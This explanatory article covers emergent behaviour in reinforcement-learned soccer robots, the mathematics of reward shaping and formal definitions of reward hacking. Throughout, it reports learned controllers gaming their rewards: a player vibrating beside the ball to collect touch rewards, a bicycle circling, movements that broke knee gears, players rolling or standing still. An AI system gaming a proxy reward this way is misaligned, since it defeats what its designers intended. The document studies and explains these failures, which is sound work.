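# Unexpected behaviour in robots that learn: soccer players and what their failures show

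## How a robot learns to play soccer, and what "emergent" means

Robot soccer is a research field and a family of competitions in which robots play soccer without human control. The best-known competition is RoboCup, whose founders set out in 1997 to build a robot team that could beat the human world champions by 2050, as Smith (2026) recounts in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*. Soccer suits researchers because it combines walking, balance, ball handling and an opponent in one task with a clear score. For a long time, engineers wrote most of the players' movements by hand. Many now let the robot learn them by trial and error in a simulator. This has produced players that move faster and more fluidly, and also movements that the engineers hadn't planned.

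A controller, or policy, is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A person writes a scripted controller by hand. The OP3, a small humanoid from the company Robotis, comes with scripts for walking, turning, kicking and getting up. The walking script repeats a fixed cycle of joint movements, and the user can adjust the length, angle and timing of the steps. The kicking script swings the leg the same way wherever the ball is. A learned controller is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose coefficients are adjusted little by little during training. Unlike a script, a network has no line of code that a programmer can identify as the one that makes the robot step left.

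### From sensing to movement, forty times a second

The process is easiest to follow in a single player. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) taught OP3 robots to play one against one on a 5 m by 4 m pitch. The Google DeepMind team published the final version in *Science Robotics* in 2024. The field has advanced since then, but the researchers described the full training schedule and reported their failures as well as their successes.

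The robot is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints. Forty times a second, its controller receives an observation, which is a list of numbers. Of these, 245 describe the robot's own body: joint angles, acceleration, rotation, the direction of gravity and the commands already sent to the joints, each for the five most recent steps. The rest give the positions of the ball, the opponent and the two goals relative to the robot, and the speeds of both players and the ball. Fourteen cameras around the pitch measure these, because the robot does not use its own camera in the main experiment. Anything not on the list cannot affect the controller's action. The list does not include a referee, for example, so the robot would not respond to one unless they collided.

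The action is another list of 20 target angles, one for each joint. A filter smooths the robot's movements by mixing one part of each new target with four parts of the previous command.

During training, the simulator also computes a reward at every step, a number that scores what the robot has just done. A reward is sparse if it is given only for the final result, such as a goal. Because a robot early in training almost never scores, designers often add shaping rewards for partial progress, such as moving towards the ball. Haarnoja and colleagues used both kinds.

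Training does not try to maximise the reward of the moment. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

return = r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + 0.99³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number 0.99 is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. At 40 steps a second, a goal one second away keeps 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of its value. At two seconds it keeps 45%, at four seconds 20% and at ten seconds less than 2%. Scoring in two seconds is therefore worth more than twice as much as scoring in four, so the designers don't need to add a separate reward for speed. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so frequent small rewards can be worth as much as a rare large one.

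To raise the return, the training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much return will follow from a given action in a given situation. The algorithm takes a recorded situation, draws 20 candidate actions from the current controller, has the critic rate them, and makes the better-rated ones more likely. In the method that the DeepMind team used, the new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(Q/η), where Q is the critic's estimate and η sets how strongly to favour the best actions. With η at 1, if the critic rates one action 2 points above another, the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. A limit on the size of each update keeps the controller from changing too much because of one overestimate. The algorithm works only with observations, actions and scores, and contains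 no description of running or tackling.

### The training, stage by stage

Haarnoja and colleagues began by training two separate skills. To teach getting up, they took three key poses from the OP3's own scripted routine, put the simulated robot on the ground and rewarded it for matching target poses between them. The target changed at random, every 1.5 seconds on average. Once the controller could reach any of these poses, setting the target to the last one, standing, made the robot get up.

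To teach scoring, the researchers put the robot on a simulated pitch against an opponent with an untrained controller, which fell over almost at once and stayed down. An attempt ended when the learner fell, went out of bounds or reached the 50-second limit, among other conditions. This stage took by far the most practice, about 580 days of simulated play compared with 70 for getting up.

The researchers then merged the two skills into one controller. The algorithm trained the new controller to imitate the scoring skill while the robot was upright, and the getting-up skill otherwise. A weight between 0 and 1 set how strongly it did so. At 1 the new controller in effect copied the old skill, and at 0 it learned from reward alone. The weight fell as the predicted return rose, and reached zero once that return passed a threshold, so the controller could improve on both skills. When Haarnoja and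 colleagues had tried training without separate skills, the players either stood still or rolled along the ground to score.

In the merging stage, the learner also began to play against earlier copies of itself, which is called self-play. The pool of opponents held an untrained player and copies from the first quarter of training, because sampling from all the copies made learning unstable. The opponents therefore improved slowly as the learner did. As a check, the team trained other players against six fixed opponents and then tested both groups against those six. The self-play group did slightly better, although it had never trained against them.

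The three training runs totalled about 912 simulated days, or two and a half years. Many copies of the simulation ran in parallel, so the runs took 240 hours of real time. The team then loaded the finished network onto the physical robots and let them play without further training. Throughout training, they had varied friction, how much extra weight the robot carried and other physical details to narrow the sim-to-real gap, the difference between performance in simulation and on the robot.

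### How the learned player compared with the script

The researchers compared the result with the scripts that come with the OP3, after tuning the walking and turning scripts on a real robot.

| Measured on the real robot | Scripted | Learned | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 181% faster |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 302% faster |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 63% less |
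| Ball speed, kick from standing | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 3% slower |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | not possible | 2.77 m/s | 34% faster than the scripted standing kick |

These margins are large, but some overstate the learned player's advantage. The learned kick was harder than the scripted one only when the robot took a few steps first, which a script that ignores the ball's position cannot do. The turning figure excludes falls. The learned player fell in 3 of 13 attempts, which the team re-ran, while the script stayed upright in all ten of its attempts. Other researchers had also done better than these scripts by tuning hand-designed walking controllers, of the type that leading RoboCup teams use, for a simulated OP3, which walked at 0.45 m/s and turned at 2.01 rad/s. The learned player's lead over those controllers is smaller, roughly 27% in walking and 42% in turning, and the comparison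 is loose because the simulated robot had unrealistically strong motors.

Much of the speed came from movements that no one had programmed. The scripted walk keeps the robot's weight over its feet and the soles nearly flat, while the learned player leans forward, pushes off from the edges of its feet and lands on its heels. It turns by spinning on the corner of one foot, and a half-turn takes two or three steps, according to DeepMind's project page. Training did not reward turning itself, but a player that faces the ball sooner scores sooner, and the discount factor makes earlier goals worth more.

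Other unplanned behaviour was tactical. Haarnoja and colleagues set up a simulated scene in which a stationary opponent had the ball. In all 10 trials, the learned player first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot, and only then turned towards the ball. In 10 control trials, with the opponent placed away from the ball, it went straight for the ball. Without these controls, the detour might have been just a habit of walking in curves. The critic's estimates also fit a blocking tactic, since predicted return was highest at positions that blocked the shot when the opponent was close to the ball.

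In another set of trials, the robot took about 30 short steps when approaching an opponent with the ball, compared with 20 longer steps when the opponent stood elsewhere. Human defenders also shorten their steps so that they can react, but the researchers could not say whether the robot did so for the same reason.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Writers on robotics call this kind of behaviour emergent, and often unpredictable too. These words cover three different claims, and one can be true of a behaviour even if the others are not.

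In the weakest sense, a behaviour is emergent if it arose from training and nobody programmed or demonstrated it. The foot pivot and the blocking run are both emergent in this sense. Getting up is only partly emergent, because its key poses came from a script.

Saying that the designers did not foresee the behaviour is a further claim. It is doubtful for the blocking run, because the training penalised conceded goals and anyone who knows soccer could have guessed that standing in front of the goal would help. Some RoboCup teams program exactly this behaviour by hand. The pivot is a better candidate, since Haarnoja and colleagues themselves cite it as a strategy that people might never have thought of.

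Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, tried to define this surprise precisely. They call a system emergent if its designer describes it in terms of small local interactions, an observer who knows the design describes its overall behaviour in a different vocabulary, and the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer. They also distinguish degrees of surprise. A mail cart that follows a painted line should cause none. Their imagined cleaning robot, which has evolved its own way of collecting litter and picks up 72% of it, causes what they call "unsurprising surprise", because its maker expected it to work but cannot fully explain why it does. That description fits the soccer player fairly well, since the researchers were counting on training to find something but did not know what. On this account, surprise depends on the observer and can wear off,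 so the pivot is less surprising once someone has pointed out the discount factor and the shape of the foot.

The most demanding claim does not depend on an observer. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The rule fits in a sentence, yet as far as anyone knew, the only way to learn whether one particular five-cell pattern would grow for ever was to run it. Bedau holds that even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through the steps, so the need for simulation does not come from people being slow at arithmetic.

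It is uncertain whether a soccer robot meets this standard, because nobody has shown that there is no shortcut for predicting the pivot from the reward. In practice no one has such a shortcut, and the only way to find out what the training would produce was to run it. The same question applies on a smaller scale to the finished controller. Its designers can simulate what it will do from one starting position of the ball and opponent, but that does not establish what it will do from another. Scripted controllers can be hard to predict too. The text of the OP3's walking script determines every joint command, but the robot's path across the floor could not be predicted from it, because the script does not correct the robot's heading and the robot often veered off course.

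None of the three claims implies that the robot acts at random. A controller may respond to a given situation in exactly the same way every time and still surprise everyone the first time.

### Unwelcome surprises from the same source

"Emergent" is also a neutral word. Ronald and Sipper note that such effects may be "a boon or a nuisance", and the same process produced both in the DeepMind soccer experiment. For example, the learned walk was fast because the player leaned forward, which worked well in simulation. On the physical robot, early versions often leaned so far that they fell on their faces. The researchers added a reward for staying within about 11.5 degrees of upright, and the final player still leans, but less.

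The knees had a similar problem. Energetic steps and kicks sent shocks through the joints and broke their gears. Broken gears didn't lower the robot's score in simulation, so training didn't discourage these movements until the team added a penalty for high forces at the knee. After that, the gears rarely broke.

In each case the training algorithm tried variations and kept those that raised the return, just as it had when it found the pivot. It could distinguish a clever use of the robot's body from a destructive one only through the reward and the simulator's physics. The people who watched the robots judged afterwards which behaviours were clever and which were destructive. The harmful discoveries were therefore as much a result of learning as the useful ones, not the result of a malfunction.

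### Robot soccer in 2026

Later work has taken learned players out of the laboratory. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, trained a controller that finds the ball with the robot's own camera instead of a ring of cameras around the pitch. Starting 1.5 m from the ball, the robot kicked it within about 1.5 seconds in any required direction. A rule-based strategy from a RoboCup runner-up needed about 2 seconds when the robot faced the goal and 5 when the goal was behind it. Part of the gain came from a hook kick, another movement absent from the human demonstrations, in which the robot pivots on one foot and sweeps the ball backwards with the other. A team from Tsinghua University won the 2025 RoboCup title for adult-size humanoids with a system that included the controller as one module. But the controller's observations cover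 only the ball and the goal, not other players, so a blocking run like the one in the DeepMind experiment could not have emerged from it.

Researchers are also teaching robots a wider range of skills. In *SkillX*, Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller to trap, dribble and shoot on a real humanoid. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), which compares recent systems, reports that an external command selects the skill. The choice of what to do therefore remains separate from the learned movement.

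The same split appears on a much larger scale in competition. On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two complete teams of humanoids played eleven against eleven for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0, according to RoboCup's announcement, *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The match lasted one half, according to *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions*, a press release from DFKI, the German research centre that runs B-Human jointly with the University of Bremen. All the teams in B-Human's division used movements learned through reinforcement learning. Many took them ready-made from the robots' manufacturer, but B-Human trained its own.

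*B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of well over 100 components in which walking, kicking and standing up are learned, but people have designed the tactics. The robots vote on a formation from a prepared list. Each robot then works out who should take which position, and it prefers the assignment whose longest walk is shortest. For example, it picks two walks of 4 m over walks of 5 m and 1 m, even though the total is greater. With ten field players, there are more than 3.6 million possible assignments. Checking them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, far too long for robots that update their decisions 60 times a second, so the team adopted a method roughly 7,000 times faster.

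Passing also follows an explicit calculation. For each teammate except the goalkeeper, the robot with the ball estimates the chance that a pass arrives and the chance that the receiver then scores, and multiplies the two. If the first is 0.8 and the second 0.3, the result is 0.24, and the robot chooses the pass over a direct shot with a 0.2 chance of going in. For defenders, B-Human's engineers wrote a rating that favours positions between an opponent and the defenders' own goal, which is close to the positioning the DeepMind player learned through self-play.

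Hand-written rules can also interact in awkward ways. When the team chooses which robot should play the ball, Hasselbring and colleagues give a bonus to the one already doing so, because otherwise the role might keep switching between players. They also tuned the system to prefer two robots chasing the ball over none. When such a rule causes a problem, an engineer can look for the number that needs changing and adjust it. To fix a problem in the learned walk, engineers usually change the reward or the simulator and train again.

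## Rewarding contact with the ball: the player that vibrated beside it

Changing the reward can create problems as well as fix them. The best-known soccer example is a player that earned a reward for scoring and a smaller one for touching the ball. The touch reward was a shaping reward, and it seemed sensible because a player has to reach the ball before it can shoot. After training, the player stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it over and over without trying to score.

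### Where the story comes from

Writers usually attribute the vibrating player to David Andre and Astro Teller, two computer scientists who entered a team in RoboCup in 1998. The evidence for the story is thin. Parr (2024) tells it in a few lines of *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, without names, a date or a description of the robot.

Andre and Teller described their players in detail in *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999) but did not mention vibrating. The team competed in RoboCup's simulator league, where software players play on a virtual pitch. Each of the eleven players was a program that ran every 100 milliseconds and chose to turn, run or kick. Andre and Teller wrote a few simple routines, such as running to the ball, and left the rest to genetic programming, a method that scores a population of programs by how well they play, then recombines and randomly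 alters them. If the vibrating player came from this project, it existed only in simulation.

The project's scoring system would also have made vibrating nearly worthless. Players earned credit for approaching and kicking the ball, but Andre and Teller scaled the scores so that each item on their list outweighed all the earlier ones combined. Kicking could add at most about a hundredth of a point to a player's score, while every goal counted a full point. Once a team could score, they wrote, the smaller items had no appreciable effect. They said they included these items because a team learning only from goals and results would have too little to learn from; they did not give an earlier failure as the reason. The team finished in mid-table with a win, a draw and a loss. It drew with a much stronger side by using an offside trap that nobody had programmed.

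The story may have lost or gained details as people retold it, but the mechanism is easy to check because it depends only on arithmetic.

### When vibrating pays more than scoring

Suppose that a goal is worth 1, that the player needs 30 steps to score, and that the attempt ends with the goal. A touch is worth 0.02, and a vibrating player touches the ball on every second step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are:

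scoring = 0.99³⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.740

vibrating = 0.02 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.005

Vibrating beside the ball earns about 36% more reward than scoring, so it is the better behaviour by the only measure that training uses, even though it looks silly as a way to play soccer. One touch is worth a fiftieth of a goal, so the designers might well have thought the touch reward harmless. But the touch reward keeps accumulating, whereas a goal is rewarded only once. Vibrating overtakes scoring at the 67th touch, which takes 3.3 seconds at 40 steps a second.

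Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Vibrating | Scoring | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.005 | 0.740 | Vibrating |
| Touch worth 0.014 | 0.704 | 0.740 | Scoring |
| Goal worth 1.5 | 1.005 | 1.110 | Scoring |
| Goal only 10 steps away | 1.005 | 0.904 | Vibrating |
| Discount factor 0.97 | 0.338 | 0.401 | Scoring |
| Discount factor 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.042 | Vibrating |

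Scoring becomes the better choice when a touch is worth less than about 0.0147, or when a goal is worth more than about 1.36. Moving the ball closer to the goal does not help, because even an immediate goal is worth only 1, which is less than the endless touches. With the original rewards, scoring wins only when the discount factor is between about 0.947 and 0.983. Above that range the endless touches add up to too much, and below it a goal 30 steps away counts for too little.

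A player could also collect touches while dribbling towards the goal. It would earn 0.262 for the touches and 0.740 for the goal, a total of 1.001, which is still just short of 1.005. Wherever the player is on the pitch, scoring would end a stream of touches worth slightly more than the goal. If play instead restarted after each goal, and the player scored every 30 steps, the goals alone would add up to 2.84. Ending an attempt at the first goal therefore helps to determine what the robot learns.

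These figures also assume a player that never misses. With a touch worth 0.014, such a player gets more reward from scoring than from vibrating, but one that scores on only half its attempts gets 0.37 from shooting and 0.70 from vibrating. Training could therefore settle on vibrating before the player has practised shooting enough to get more reward from it. Designers can weight scoring far more heavily than intermediate behaviour, as Haarnoja and colleagues did by giving scoring a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05.

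### The bicycle that rode in circles

A better-documented case from the same period involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, which was 1,000 m away according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 m radius near the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward they had written rewarded this behaviour.

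Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre gained towards a distant goal and nothing for each metre lost. On one lap of a circle with a radius of 30 m, the bicycle moves 60 m closer to the goal and then 60 m away, so it earns 60. Without discounting, 17 laps earn more than riding all the way to the goal, and the bicycle can keep circling after that.

Parr's slides also include this story, but in their version the extra reward is for balancing, and the bicycle circles because turning towards the goal would risk a fall. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a different mechanism. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the details of the soccer story in the slides, since no comparable first-hand description is available to check them against.

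Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right, a step right gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so moving back and forth gains 1 point per round trip for as long as it continues. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, a round trip loses 2 points, the same as under the original rewards.

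### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer first chooses a potential, written Φ, which is a number attached to each state, meaning each complete situation of the robot and its surroundings. The potential might be higher when the ball is closer, for example. The shaping reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then

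F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof is short if one adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt of n steps, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does. Each step's reward is discounted as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

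The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. What remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

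For the soccer player, let the potential be 0.02 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Losing contact now gives a reward of −0.02, and regaining it gives 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0198. A player that starts in contact collects a total of −0.02 from these rewards whether it vibrates for ever or goes on to score. Overall, vibrating is worth −0.02 and scoring about 0.72. The gap of 0.74 is the same as it would be with no touch reward.

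A robot earns exactly nothing by going in a loop only if the discount factor is 1, although people sometimes summarise the theorem without that condition. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. If the discount factor is 0.99, a robot that stands still at a potential of −10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. With discounting, this adds up to 10 over an endless attempt. A robot that walks to the goal earns more, because it collects the same total of 10 and the reward for the goal as well.

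### Where the attempt ends

The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is a problem when attempts end, because the robot's actions affect which state it ends in. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot gets 990 for entering the first and 109.9 for entering the second. Shaping therefore makes the total for the state with no reward about nine times the total for the other. With these potentials, the robot gets more for entering the first state at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

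The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. The returns then go back to 0 and 100. Grześ applies this to time limits as well as goals. Suppose having the ball is worth a potential of 5 and the designers stop every attempt after 100 steps. If the potential isn't set to zero at the time limit, a player that keeps the ball until time runs out gets 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 5, about 1.83, while the goal in the earlier example was worth 0.74.

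Under this condition, when only goals earn a reward, every attempt from the same starting point that ends without a goal has the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes. A shot that hits the post therefore earns no more in total than never leaving the starting position. The shaping can still help, because it rewards progress as soon as the player makes it.

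### Why other forms can be safe but carry no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in the one the designer is using. The touch reward of 0.014 doesn't have this form, yet scoring still earns more than vibrating in the example. But the designer could only know that by working out how long a goal takes and how often a player can touch the ball, which isn't necessary with a potential-based reward. On a physical robot, both quantities depend on the motors, the floor and the opponent, and can't be known exactly in advance.

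### What the theorem leaves open

According to the theorem, adding a potential-based term does not change the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If designers count touches as part of the task, vibrating is the best policy both before and after the term is added. Likewise, if the original reward omits fouls or damage to the robot, the added term will not make the best policy account for them. The theorem does not help designers decide what belongs in the original reward.

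The theorem also does not cover what a learning algorithm will find in a limited time. The choice of potential can help or hinder learning. The ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state, since the robot would then need to look only one step ahead. Anyone who knew those returns would already have solved the problem, so designers use estimates. For a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. A misleading potential can waste a great deal of practice, although it does not change which policy is best.

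Most experiments on such rewards used small grids or simple machines. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the rewards on a much harder problem, teaching a simulated MIT Humanoid to run (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). The controller moved ten leg joints and had to follow commands for speed and turning. The three shaping rewards were for keeping the torso upright, holding the body at a height of 0.6 m, and keeping the legs symmetrical and facing forward. The researchers trained ten controllers with these as ordinary rewards, ten with them in potential-based form, and ten without them.

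The potential-based controllers learned only slightly faster and reached only slightly higher returns on the original reward, but their returns were much more consistent between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 without shaping. Without shaping, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell or went out of control in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this.

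Ordinary and potential-based shaping differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its original value. With high weights, ordinary shaping made the robots concentrate on the shaping reward at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the original weights, ordinary shaping held the body at 0.596 m, almost exactly the target height, while the potential-based robots ran at 0.639 m. Potential-based shaping worked over a much wider range of weights, a practical advantage for designers who spend much of their time adjusting them. However, the controllers with ordinary shaping followed the speed commands most closely.

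The study is an imperfect test of the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that learning was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they replaced it there with 1 and kept 0.99 everywhere else. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. The shaping terms no longer cancel exactly, and each state leaves behind one hundredth (1 − 0.99) of its potential. This is equivalent to adding an ordinary shaping reward at 1% of its strength. That bias is small, which fits the robots' tolerance of large weights, but a big enough potential could still change the best policy.

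*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. It also reports that one method for converting arbitrary advice into a potential was later found to alter the best policy. The researchers who found the flaw proposed reducing the shaping reward to zero by the end of training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during learning. Researchers do not yet know how quickly a reward can change without destabilising the learner.

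Humanoid soccer uses both kinds of shaping today. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* describes a potential-based reward for balance, which compares the robot's motion with the area its feet can support and also accounts for its height. This reward is meant to guide the robot just before a fall, when its other rewards give little guidance. The KAIST team behind the system did not test the term separately, so its contribution is unknown. Most of the other rewards have the ordinary form. In the five kicking controllers with training records, imitating human movement supplied 76–85% of the positive reward during kicks, and shooting only 10–15%. The team also manually cut the reward for staying upright to a tenth until the robot touched the ball, because otherwise standing still would have been a worthwhile strategy, a milder form of the vibrating player's problem.

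### When a stand-in reward cannot mislead

Potential-based shaping keeps the original reward and adds guidance, but designers often don't have the reward they want, so they train on a substitute, called a proxy. Touches of the ball are a proxy for useful play. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy and makes the real result worse.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. They call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true one, and unhackable otherwise. The rewards in an unhackable pair may still differ, because two policies can have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

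In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Omitting the kitchen changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse their ranking.

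The same proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, although neither reward has changed. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The first scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.5, but lower on the owner's reward, 1 to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this applies beyond the example. If the available policies include every way of assigning probabilities to actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Probabilities can be adjusted by any small amount, so wherever two rewards weigh the actions differently, some adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds if poor policies are excluded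 and only those with close to the maximum return remain.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. This result is of little help for robots like the DeepMind players, because their training adjusts the probabilities of actions gradually rather than choosing from a finite list. Potential-based shaping passes the strict test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The touch reward of 0.014 fails because it ranks vibrating, with a return of 0.704, above scoring in 40 steps, with a return of 0.669, though still below scoring in 30 steps.

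Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never come across the two policies that prove it. They mention an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which a robot with continuously moving joints does not have. It gives designers a reason to check what training has produced, but they can't use it to estimate how likely a failure is.

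*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, defines reward hacking by what training produces. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when a base policy, such as an ordinary player, acts. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one. Touching the ball would probably qualify as a correlated proxy, since ordinary players have to touch the ball to score. The vibrating player's behaviour would still count as reward hacking, because it never scores and even a poor player sometimes does.

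## Rewarding only goals: the player that rolled along the ground

Because the touch reward led to the vibrating player, a designer might drop all extra rewards and reward only goals. Haarnoja and colleagues tried this in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. They left out the separately trained skills for getting up and scoring, and based the player's reward only on goals scored and conceded. The player never learned to get up, and instead rolled along the ground to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg.

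The team also trained players without the two skills but with the full reward of the main experiment, which includes a penalty for lying on the ground. These players learned to get up and then stood still. They never walked or scored, although walking forward and approaching the ball would both have earned reward.

### Why training stopped at rolling and at standing

Both kinds of player had reached a local optimum, a solution that small changes do not improve, though a very different one would get a higher return. The training algorithm tries actions close to those the controller already favours, so it can get stuck when every small step towards a better behaviour lowers the return.

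The set-up made rolling easy to discover. In the full game, a fall did not end the attempt, and the player began two-thirds of its attempts lying on its front or back. Clumsy movements on the ground could bring it to the ball and sometimes produce a goal, which training could then reinforce. Getting partway up earned no reward. A player that could stand but not yet walk would soon fall again, losing time it could have spent rolling.

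Yet walking would have earned more under the same reward. In simulation, the finished player started face down and first touched the ball after 4.6 seconds on average, so a goal after about 6 seconds is realistic. Suppose that a goal is worth 1,000 points and that rolling takes twice as long:

walking = 1,000 × 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 90

rolling = 1,000 × 0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 8

The 12 seconds for rolling is a guess, but walking wins whenever it is the faster way to score and works as often.

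For the standing player, the published weights allow a closer calculation. Standing upright earns 0.02 points a step, or 2 points over an endless attempt. Walking towards the ball at 0.5 m/s adds 0.075 a step. Lying on the ground costs 0.5 a step, and the player also loses the 0.02 for being upright. Now suppose a beginner walks for one second, falls, takes a second to get up and then stands still. Compared with a player that never moved, it gains and loses:

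one second of walking: 0.075 × 33.1 ≈ +2.5

one second on the ground: −0.52 × 33.1 × 0.669 ≈ −11.5

Here 33.1 is the discounted value of one point per step for 40 steps, and 0.669 is the further discount for falling a second later. Trying to walk leaves the player 9 points worse off. Until it can score, walking is worthwhile only if it averages about 5.7 seconds between falls. A beginner falls much sooner, so training makes it try to walk less often before practice can improve its walking. A goal six seconds away would be worth 90 points, but the player never gets that far. The calculation leaves out the opponent and the penalty for strain on the knees, which would make walking slightly less attractive.

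### The final reward, term by term

The reward that produced the finished player has eight terms. The table gives each one's effect in points, after weighting.

| Term | What earns or loses points | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The player scores | +1,000 per goal | Defines the task |
| Conceding | The opponent scores | −1,000 per goal | Defines the task |
| Forward velocity | Moving forward | +2 per second at 0.5 m/s | Easier exploration |
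| Velocity to ball | Moving towards the ball | +1 per second at 0.5 m/s | Easier exploration |
| Interference | Moving towards an opponent less than 1 m away | Up to −40 per second | Fewer fouls |
| Termination | Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | −20 per second | Getting up quickly, not falling, staying in bounds |
| Upright posture | Keeping the body close to vertical | Up to +0.8 per second | Fewer falls on the real robot |
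| Knee torque | High forces at the knees | Depends on the force | Fewer broken gears |

Haarnoja and colleagues added the terms for upright posture and knee torque after seeing robots fall forward and break their knee gears. The posture reward starts to shrink at a tilt of 11.5 degrees and falls to zero at 23 degrees, so a robot leaning at 17 degrees gets about half. The knee penalty applies only to torque peaks above 5 newton metres.

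The team says the interference term is meant to discourage players from obstructing and fouling each other, but does not report having seen fouls. The penalty is the cosine of the angle between the player's direction of movement and the direction of the opponent. Heading straight for the opponent incurs the full penalty, heading 60 degrees to one side incurs half, and passing at a right angle incurs none. No term penalises contact, so a player that clips an opponent while crossing in front of it can commit what a referee would call a foul without losing a point.

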